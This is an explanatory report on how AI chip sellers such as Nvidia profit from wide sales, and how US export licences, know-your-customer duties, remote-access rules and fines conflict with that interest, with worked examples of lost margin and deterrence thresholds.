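# AI chip sellers' interest in wide sales and its conflict with controls on who may use the chips

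## AI chips, the companies that sell them and the kinds of control

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest seller is the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has required an export licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a particular place or buyer, or for a particular use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences.

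Chip sellers earn more when they have more buyers, but controls on chips work by refusing some buyers, checking others, or monitoring how they use the chips. The severity of this conflict depends on how much a sale is worth, who is harmed if a buyer misuses the chips, and how much the seller can find out about the buyer.

### What an AI chip does

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and running the model (inference) applies them to a question. Both require multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, an enormous number of times. An AI chip does many of these calculations at once, which distinguishes it from a traditional computer processor, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

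The design of Nvidia's AI chips comes from the graphics chips for PC games that its three founders set out to make in 1993. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Nvidia then moved investment towards AI.

Training and serving the largest models takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, wired together in a data centre, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports that most of the world's AI computing power goes into running models (inference) rather than training them, and cites an older Nvidia estimate that put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of the workload. The market for AI chips therefore extends beyond the few laboratories that train the best-known models to anyone who serves a model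 to many users. People in the field call this computing power "compute", whether the user owns or rents it.

Much of the argument over US rules has concerned Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and closely related chips. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and uses up to 700 watts.

### From the designer to the renter

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures it. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A packaging step then joins the finished silicon to stacks of fast memory. The H100 has five stacks, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank.

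At the manufacturing stage, nobody knows who the final user will be. TSMC has an order from Nvidia but can't see which data centre the chip will end up in. A foundry's knowledge matters more when the chip's designer is obscure, because the designer may itself be a party that the rules exclude. US rules therefore require foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is controlled unless they can overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

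Nvidia offers the H100 in its own eight-chip machine, the DGX, and in servers that partner companies build with four or eight chips. When a partner builds the server, the partner is Nvidia's customer. Nvidia can ask who will run the machine, but it has to rely on the partner's answer.

The server maker may deliver straight to a data centre or sell to a distributor, a wholesaler that resells the servers. A distributor sees a company name, a delivery address and a payment, but cannot tell from the order form whether the company will use the server or pass it on. Resale is therefore one of the points where diversion can occur, meaning that a chip reaches a buyer, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow.

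Many AI chips end up at cloud companies, which install them and rent them out. Some of these companies also sell many other products, while others, known as neoclouds, specialise in renting out AI chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that renting is the more common way to use an AI chip. The cloud company knows more about the user than any earlier firm in the supply chain because it has the customer's account and bills, and a record of how many chips the customer ran and for how long.

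A cloud company may still not know what its customer computed. Sastry and colleagues note that data-centre owners would have to monitor and report on their customers' use to tell AI work from other work, and that this would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. The H100 also has a mode, which Nvidia markets as Confidential Computing, that isolates a whole workload inside the hardware. This protects the customer's data and presumably also limits what the cloud company can observe. The customer may also have its own customers, whom the cloud company never meets.

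A handful of firms at the top of the supply chain can withhold AI chips, but the companies at the bottom know the most about who uses them. Much of the difficulty of controlling chips comes from this gap.

### Total processing performance

A rule that restricts powerful chips needs a number for power. US law uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

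TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps the chip could in theory perform each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, for example 16 bits, or 8 bits in a coarser format that runs faster. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

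Speeds on a datasheet usually include the factor of 2 already, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet speed by the bit length. There is one catch. Nvidia lists the H100's main version at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. An earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high. The law counts only the speed without sparsity. For the H100 this gives:

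1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit format leads to the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 TPP covers smaller chips with a lot of computing power for their size, defined as a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. A further tier covers less dense chips from 1,600 or 2,400 TPP upwards. IFP's description of the H100 as almost ten times over the threshold fits the 1,600 threshold, not the 4,800 one.

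TPP measures only arithmetic. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, contains the same piece of silicon and so has the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. According to IFP, performance in inference depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Two chips with identical TPP can therefore differ considerably in value to a customer who runs models rather than trains them.

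### Why governments reach for the hardware

Besides compute, AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to control any of these. The idea of controlling AI through compute goes back at least to 2018, when T. Hwang wrote about it. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set it out at length in February 2024. They base their argument on four properties of compute.

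Large clusters of chips are detectable. By the paper's calculation, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. According to the paper, however, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

Someone who holds chips can prevent others from using them, even by just unplugging a cable. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, access is much harder to restrict because anybody can copy it at almost no cost. According to the paper, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Computing hardware also has a finite capacity, so two users can't use the same part of it at the same time.

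The third property of chips is that they can be counted and measured. Each chip has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth, which lets officials set a threshold such as 4,800 TPP. No comparable figure exists for the talent of a research team.

Few firms supply AI chips. By the paper's figures, which are now dated, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the design market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes in 2020, and ASML was the only maker of its kind of chipmaking machine. This concentration makes control feasible because there are few companies to monitor. It also means that a rule on AI chips mainly affects Nvidia's sales, which gives Nvidia a strong interest in the rule.

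Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and did not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of them. The ratings are their judgement rather than a measurement, though the contrast between compute and algorithms seems hard to dispute.

The argument holds for industrial-scale compute. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and some specialised models are dangerous even though they need little compute. Chip controls can do little about either, and the authors recommend excluding small-scale computing from them.

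### Four kinds of control

Limits on sale are the oldest kind of control. The government requires a licence for each shipment of a named class of chips to certain destinations. Much depends on the presumption officials start from when they review an application. Under the 2023 rule, this was denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and approval for most buyers in the other places the rule covered. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls this change significant.

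Export limits on AI chips are based on the chips' specifications, so a company can design chips that stay within them. The 2022 rule set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the connection between chips. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nvidia responded with the A800, at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, at 300. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to both chips in 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to fit the revised thresholds.

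Know-your-customer (KYC) duties put work on the seller, which must find out who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer will do with the product. The 2023 rule added five red flags, which are warning signs meant to help exporters comply.

The two kinds of control described so far cover the physical movement of chips. Limits on rented use cover remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network without possessing them. BIS added a control of this kind in November 2026 with the remote-access rule.

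Some controls would be built into the chip itself. One is location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious ones: a physical cap on how many chips a user can network together, a way to enforce rules on a chip remotely, and a lock that several parties must open before a risky training run can start. They present these as exploratory ideas that need more analysis.

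Each kind of control burdens the seller differently. A limit on sales removes customers outright. A customer check takes staff and time, but the seller loses the sale only if the customer fails it. A limit on renting out chips first affects the cloud company, which then orders fewer chips from the seller. A control function built into the chip changes the product for every buyer, including those nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

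### Two purposes

Governments and researchers want two different things from these controls, and public debate often runs them together.

One purpose of the controls is to deny powerful computing to a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule in the series, cited China's defence modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian technology to military needs. The 2023 rule cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The harm is grave, but the rules attribute the danger to a particular set of users.

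The other purpose is to prevent dangerous use by anyone. Sastry and colleagues discuss both reckless and malicious development, and their concerns include a model that helps design new pathogens and one that spreads through computer networks like a worm. Some of these risks could arise inside the company that built the model, whatever its nationality, before it releases anything.

A control can serve the first of these aims without serving the other at all. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that diversion is more likely there. It exempts companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

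Suppose an American company and a Malaysian company each want 10,000 AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Under this provision, only the Malaysian company needs a licence. This distinction is defensible as a way of keeping chips out of Chinese hands, if one thinks an American company is less likely to pass them on. But it does nothing to prevent dangerous use, because the exemption depends on where the parent company is based. An American laboratory could train a dangerous model in that data centre without any safeguards and still qualify.

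Another part of the same rule does take account of use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But that exception only separates more worrying uses from less worrying ones among companies from China and the other embargoed countries.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closer to the wider purpose of preventing dangerous use of AI chips. It required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the remaining controls target rival states, so evidence that they keep chips from China does not show that they prevent dangerous use in general.

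### US rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The sequence of rules includes several reversals. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) described each new set of rules as building on earlier ones, but within weeks BIS had dropped one of those sets.

- 7 October 2022: BIS issued the first controls on advanced AI chips for China and on chips for Chinese supercomputers.
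- 17 October 2023: BIS revised the chip test around TPP and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to more countries, with effect from 17 November.
- 15 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for some model weights.
- January 2025: BIS also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the source of the presumption that foundries and packagers must overcome.
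- 25 March 2025: BIS added further companies in China's AI, chip and quantum computing sectors to the Entity List, its register of restricted parties.
- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, according to the trade site TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H100*.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Nvidia announced that the Commerce Department would license the H20 for China after all.
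- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News reports.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips for China to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

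## What one more sale is worth to the seller

A control that makes a company turn away a buyer costs the company money, but usually less than the price of the order. How much less depends on what happens to the chips the buyer would have received.

### The loss from refusing a buyer

A seller with spare supply can serve everyone who asks. If it refuses an order, nobody else takes those chips, so it makes fewer of them and saves the cost. For each chip:

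loss = price − cost of making the chip

A seller that has sold out has a queue. If it refuses one buyer, the chips go to the next. It pays to make them either way, so the cost drops out of the calculation:

loss = this buyer's price − the next buyer's price

An invented order shows how far apart the two results can be. A customer wants 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, and the seller's gross margin is 75 per cent. Gross margin is the share of the price left over after the cost of making the product, so each chip costs $7,500 to make. If the seller has spare supply, refusing the order costs it:

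1,000 × ($30,000 − $7,500) = $22.5 million

If the seller has sold out and the next buyer pays 10 per cent less, refusing costs it:

1,000 × ($30,000 − $27,000) = $3 million

If the next buyer pays the full price, the seller loses nothing except perhaps some time.

The size and price of this order are made up, but the margin is realistic. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives a gross margin of 75.0 per cent for the quarter to 26 July 2026. The operating margin, which also deducts research, salaries and other running costs, works out at about 66 per cent. One order doesn't change those costs, so gross margin is the better guide to what an order is worth. But it is an average over all products, and a particular chip may earn much less.

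The seller can also lose more than its margin if it has already made the chips. Refusing the order then saves nothing, and if nobody else wants the chips, the seller loses the whole $30 million, less whatever it can recover from the parts. A chip made for a single country's market carries this risk, as Nvidia found with the H20 in 2025.

### Did Nvidia have chips to spare?

In the results Nvidia (2025) published in November 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips that includes the H100.) That means cloud companies had rented out all their GPUs, not necessarily that Nvidia had run out of chips to sell. But Nvidia also had a long order book. Longport reported that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, saw $500 billion of revenue ahead from its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin,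 over 2025 and 2026.

In August 2026, Kress told analysts on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, which ends in late January 2028. Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70 per cent because its suppliers could not deliver enough to support faster growth, and she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year. In November she raised the growth forecast to 75 per cent and said demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

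All of this comes from a company talking to its investors, who like to hear that demand is strong. Rental prices are a partial check, because the cloud companies and their customers know them too. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Kress told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, so a doubled rent on a chip released in 2022 is hard to explain without a shortage.

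Nvidia's growing inventory seems to be evidence against this. It rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, or about four months of sales measured at cost. Nvidia said it was stocking up for the launch of Rubin, which looks credible because Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the following quarter.

Nvidia's newest chips therefore seem to have been sold out from late 2025 through late 2026. Nvidia honoured the prices it had already agreed even while its own costs rose, and it did not auction its chips to the highest bidder. The next buyer in the queue would therefore probably have paid about the same price. Nvidia also planned higher prices for fiscal 2028, so a chip that went to a later buyer might earn more.

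The shortage did not cover everything Nvidia made. The H20 had few takers outside China, however long the queue for Blackwell was.

Nvidia also pays for some of the demand itself. On the August call, Kress estimated that AI laboratories needing Nvidia's financial backing would make up roughly a quarter of the next year's business. If this year's revenue is 100, next year's demand is 200, supply is 170, and the backed laboratories account for about 42. If they bought nothing without Nvidia's help, demand would fall to about 158, which is less than supply. That assumption is extreme, since the laboratories would surely buy something and other customers might take up part of the rest. Still, the shortage is less secure than the headline figures suggest.

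### Why a sold-out seller still wants more buyers

The calculation so far counts only one order, but buyers of AI chips come back. A sold-out seller may therefore object to controls even though it loses little by refusing a single order, because it could also lose the buyer's later orders.

Suppose that refusing the hypothetical order makes the customer 20 percentage points more likely to give its next order, of the same size, to a rival, and that the shortage has ended by then. The expected loss on that later order is 20 per cent of $22.5 million, or $4.5 million, more than the $3 million lost today. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the real probability, but future orders can easily matter more than the present one, and a seller has several reasons to want them from many different customers.

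Very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products. The table shows their purchases beside those of all other buyers, including neoclouds, AI start-ups, industrial companies and governments. The figures come from Nvidia, Tom's Hardware and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($bn) | Data centres ($bn) | Hyperscalers ($bn) | Other data-centre buyers ($bn) | Gross margin |
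|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 74.8% |

Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, Libnanews reports. A decision by one of them can therefore move Nvidia's revenue by billions of dollars. A direct customer may be a server maker that sells to many users, so these three companies do not necessarily run a third of Nvidia's new chips.

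Some of the largest users are also becoming competitors. Google rents out its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and has begun to sell systems built on them. Microsoft has also designed an AI processor, and an analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on custom chips. A buyer with its own chip can bargain because it has an alternative. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at the venture firm Theory Ventures, asked in Observer whether it was healthy for Nvidia to sell to companies developing competing chips. An analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, and Kress did not answer directly, according to Tom's Hardware.

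Smaller buyers rarely have this option. Kress described them in August as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". They need a single supplier for chips, networking and software. Their share of data-centre sales rose from 31 to 44 per cent in a year.

The change is somewhat smaller than it looks. Nvidia acknowledges that hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds when their own data centres are full, so part of what the neoclouds buy serves the same few companies. The smaller buyers' share also fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent between July and October 2026.

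Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its software platform. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes sets of programs it has built on CUDA for particular industries, including self-driving cars and healthcare. A company that has written its own programs with CUDA would have to rewrite or at least retest them before moving to another maker's chips. As more people use CUDA, more tools and trained programmers become available, which makes Nvidia's chips more attractive even to new customers.

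A sold-out seller has a reason to prefer many small buyers to one large one. Ten thousand chips bring in the same revenue whether one company buys them or a hundred do, but a hundred companies employ more teams of programmers, and each team that learns Nvidia's CUDA software is a likely future customer. Huang made a related claim in August, that nearly all open models, which anyone can download and run, run on Nvidia because its chips are everywhere.

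This lock-in may be weaker than it appears, because the evidence for it here comes from Nvidia, and companies that have used Nvidia's chips for years are now designing their own. Lock-in apparently does not hold a customer with enough engineers and enough at stake. It probably holds a hospital group or a small start-up much better, which gives Nvidia another reason to value such customers.

**A fall in demand**
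Nvidia has promised to buy parts years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because it was securing memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware's breakdown, $118 billion of the October total falls due after January 2028, the earliest date at which Kress expected the shortage to end.

If demand dropped, these contracts would make each sale worth more to the seller. The formula for spare supply assumes that a seller who refuses an order saves the cost of making the chips. A seller who must pay for the memory anyway saves much less, so its loss from refusing rises from the margin towards the full price. A company with such contracts therefore has good reason to build up its customer base while demand is still high enough for it to choose among buyers.

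More customers help a seller only if their orders do not all fall at the same time. Kress told analysts that venture capital funds put over $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70 per cent of such money is spent on computing power. Neoclouds rent computing power to many of these companies. Start-ups, neoclouds and laboratories would probably all cut their orders in the same year if investors lost interest in AI, though governments might be steadier customers.

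### Financing the neoclouds

A neocloud has to find land, power and a building before it can use any chips, and then borrow heavily to pay for the chips. Nvidia warns in its annual report that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects, which could delay their purchases. It has responded by backing them with its own credit.

In the main arrangement, Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum income. Lenders typically want one tenant to sign a long lease for a neocloud's whole capacity before they finance a data centre. Nvidia instead commits to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and the lender can treat that money as secure. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the neocloud's rent above the minimum. "We get paid twice", Kress said in August, once for the hardware and again through the rent.

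These agreements came to $36 billion in July 2026 and $32 billion in October. Nvidia can reduce or drop some of its commitments if a neocloud fails to raise the money or install the equipment in time, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Nvidia also guarantees leases, paying the landlord if the tenant defaults. In July its guarantees for neoclouds had a ceiling of $3.5 billion.

A much larger guarantee supports OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to back a campus in Ohio, built by the energy company SB Energy, where OpenAI will lease space for Nvidia hardware for 20 years. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion and takes effect in phases as the buildings become ready. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware at the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72 per cent, one generation would yield a gross profit of $108 billion to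 $144 billion, which is more than the whole guarantee. Observer reports that by October the ceiling on all of Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion, and that Nvidia had not yet had to pay anything on them.

Nvidia also buys shares in its customers. It had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories by August. Tunguz (2026) counted $101 billion of equity in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia (2026) reported that the listed shares on its balance sheet rose from $12.9 billion to $30.2 billion in the quarter to 26 April 2026, though rising share prices may account for much of the increase.

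Tunguz also counts longer payment terms as help for the smaller buyers. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter ending in July, up from 45. His reading looks doubtful, because Nvidia attributes the change to large orders from customers with good credit ratings, who would not need such help.

Kress anticipated that some people would call this circular, since Nvidia supports companies that then buy its products. She argued that the risk was limited because Nvidia's chips suit any customer and can go to someone else if one fails. That is true during a shortage but less reassuring in a slump, when several tenants might default at once and few others would want the chips. In November she told investors that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees and investments, as other sources of capital had become available.

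Nvidia's financial interest in its chips no longer ends with the sale, which is the important change for controls. Under a revenue-sharing agreement, Nvidia earns more when the neocloud's chips are busy and may have to pay if they stand idle. A rule that stops the neocloud from serving certain renters can therefore cost Nvidia money on chips it sold years earlier. The same contracts might also let Nvidia require the neocloud to check its customers.

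### Sales to governments

Nvidia calls computing power that a country builds for its own use sovereign AI. These sales more than tripled over the year to July 2026 and mostly went through regional neoclouds, according to the August call. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that they had again more than tripled by the October results. Nvidia's published breakdown for July counts governments among the other data-centre buyers and gives no separate dollar amount for them, so the sales could still be small if they grew from a small base.

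Besides money, governments can offer land and electricity. Kress observed that a country can allot both to a local cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia expects about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin, compared with roughly $18 billion with Hopper. A government that sets aside a gigawatt of power thus lets Nvidia make a sale it could not make to an American cloud company, however many chips that company wanted.

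Nvidia's list of regional partners includes companies in Armenia, India, Taiwan, Australia and Malaysia, and one that operates across Africa. Export licences apply most directly to growth in markets like these. A rule that slows sales to Malaysia, for instance, costs Nvidia little while American buyers are waiting for the same chips, but it endangers a market that Nvidia expects to need later.

### What restrictions have cost so far

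The broadest estimate covers far more than AI chips. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues looked at American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. They used an event study, a method that compares how a company's shares moved around an announcement with the movement expected given the rest of the market, and attributes the difference to the announcement. The affected suppliers' combined shortfall was about $130 billion in market value.

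A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in all future years, so this method can capture the loss of later orders, which a single quarter's sales cannot. But investors' expectations may have been wrong. The method also misses anything they had already foreseen, and it can pick up the effects of other news from the same days. The study also found that American suppliers dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not target, so the total may include losses from companies' own caution. The study covers suppliers in many industries, so it does not show how much a sold-out AI chip maker loses from one refused order.

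When the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had chips in stock and had promised to buy more parts. It took a $4.5 billion charge for these, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its filing, and reversed $180 million of it a quarter later. The $4.5 billion was about a tenth of revenue in the quarter when Nvidia took the charge, and it reduced that quarter's gross margin from about 71 per cent to about 61 per cent. It was 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the whole fiscal year, which was $215.9 billion.

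The charge covers only what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend, so the profit it would have made on those chips is an additional loss. Much of the damage came from how sudden the rule was. With enough warning, Nvidia could have stopped ordering parts for the H20 and would have lost only the profit, or less if it could have used the same factory capacity for other chips.

Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover after the US government agreed to license the chip. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Huang estimated at the time that China could be worth about $50 billion a year if Nvidia could ship better products there. He was arguing for permission to sell, and even if his estimate was right, it would overstate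 the loss, because while Nvidia was short of supply, chips for China would partly have replaced chips for other customers.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China were small in 2026. In the quarter to July they made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. They rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That was about 2 per cent of the quarter's total revenue of $115.8 billion. At Nvidia's average margin, those sales would have earned a gross profit of $1.8 billion. The true amount was probably lower, since Kress had said in August that the Hopper shipments, on which the US government takes a 25 per cent cut, were lowering that average.

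Both US policy and Chinese regulators limited these sales. The regulators held back approval for large imports of the H200 because they wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, according to The Indian Express. It cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show China sales of at most $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October, or about $5,500 for each of those chips. Either the count is too high or most of the chips are not included in those sales.

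Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent, for the quarter after October. The forecast included no data-centre computing sales to China. Analysts had expected $125.25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The forecast's margin of $3.9 billion either way is larger than the China sales it no longer included.

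The forecast quarter has an extra week, which makes the increase look slightly larger. Over the usual 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, still some $5 billion more than the quarter before. According to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, Kress gave investors much the same explanation as the sold-out formula. She said new export controls had come out that week, but demand far exceeded supply, so she expected Nvidia's performance to remain strong.

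## Harm the seller does not pay for, and the licences, fees and fines meant to correct it

A chip sale can harm people other than the buyer and the seller. Economists call such harm an external cost. In the textbook case, a factory pays for its coal and wages but not for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours' washing, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for that damage too.

The price of an AI chip covers silicon, memory and design, but not the damage someone might do with it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200 sales to China, names some of the damage the US government fears. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The people such weapons would hit are not parties to the sale. A reckless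 or malicious user in any country might also release an engineered pathogen or launch a large computer attack. Those victims would not be parties to the sale either, and the January rule does little to protect them.

Pricing these harms requires estimating how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do and how much a single order adds to the risk. The last is probably the hardest to estimate, because a dangerous project needs more than chips, and a buyer refused by one seller may find similar chips elsewhere.

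Suppose the invented order of 1,000 chips for $30 million slightly raises the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 million if the order adds one chance in 100,000, $10 million if it adds one in 10,000, and $100 million if it adds one in 1,000. No available evidence could distinguish between these three probabilities, yet the right decision about the order depends on which is correct.

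### Why the victims rarely recover anything from the seller

If victims could sue the seller for the full damage, the seller would have to weigh that harm like any other cost. But a victim would first have to show which chips the attacker used and trace them back through a cloud company, a distributor and a server maker, without the attacker's help if it was a foreign army. Courts are also generally reluctant to blame the supplier of a lawful product for someone else's deliberate misuse of it, at least when the supplier didn't know. And a large enough disaster could cost more than the seller is worth, so the seller could not pay for all the damage.

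Penalties under export law mostly go to the government, so they do not fill this gap. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, criminal cases from BIS investigations brought in nearly $84 million in fines and more than $81 million in forfeited property in fiscal 2025. Restitution, which is meant for victims, came to a little over $5 million.

### Two tests for the same order

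The seller and society at large should therefore refuse an order under different conditions:

Seller refuses if: its gain < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Society wants refusal if: expected harm > seller's gain + buyer's gain

The harm affects the seller's test only through the penalty, and only if the government considers the harm when setting it.

Suppose the 1,000 chips are worth $40 million to the buyer, who pays $30 million. If the seller has chips to spare, it gains $22.5 million and the buyer gains $10 million, so the sale is worthwhile for society unless the expected harm exceeds $32.5 million. Now suppose chips are scarce, and the seller can sell the same chips to a second buyer, who would pay $27 million and to whom they are worth $36 million. Refusing the first buyer then costs society only $4 million, the difference in the chips' value to the two buyers. If the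 second buyer is harmless, any expected harm above $4 million justifies the refusal. A shortage therefore lowers the cost of strict controls to society as well as to the seller.

It can be disputed whether the sum should include the buyer's gain. A government that sees the buyer as a military rival would leave the gain out or count it as part of the harm. If the government is worried about dangerous use by anyone, most buyers are ordinary businesses, and ignoring their losses is hard to justify.

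### When a fine deters

The usual way of thinking about the seller's test comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Enforcement also costs money, so in Becker's account, as summarised in Fleury (2019), *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, a society should choose the punishment and the chance of conviction that together minimise its total loss. A fine ten times as large can in principle deter as much as ten times as many inspections, and raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, while investigators are expensive.

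US law sets the largest civil fine at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is greater. For the invented order the maximum is $60 million. The seller breaks even when the chance of paying it equals its gain divided by the fine:

With spare supply: $22.5 million ÷ $60 million = 37.5 per cent

Sold out: $3 million ÷ $60 million = 5 per cent

The maximum fine deters a seller only if the expected chance of a penalty is high enough to outweigh the gain from the sale. That chance must exceed 37.5 per cent for a seller with spare chips and 5 per cent for one that has sold out. If the buyer's later orders also matter to the sold-out seller, adding the $4.5 million it expected to lose on the next order raises its gain to $7.5 million and the threshold to 12.5 per cent.

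The chance that the seller is fined is also lower than the chance that somebody discovers the diverted chips, because BIS must then show that the seller, and not just a distributor further down the chain, broke the law. If investigators discover one diversion in five and can hold the seller responsible in one in five of those cases, the chance of a fine is 4 per cent, which is below every threshold just given.

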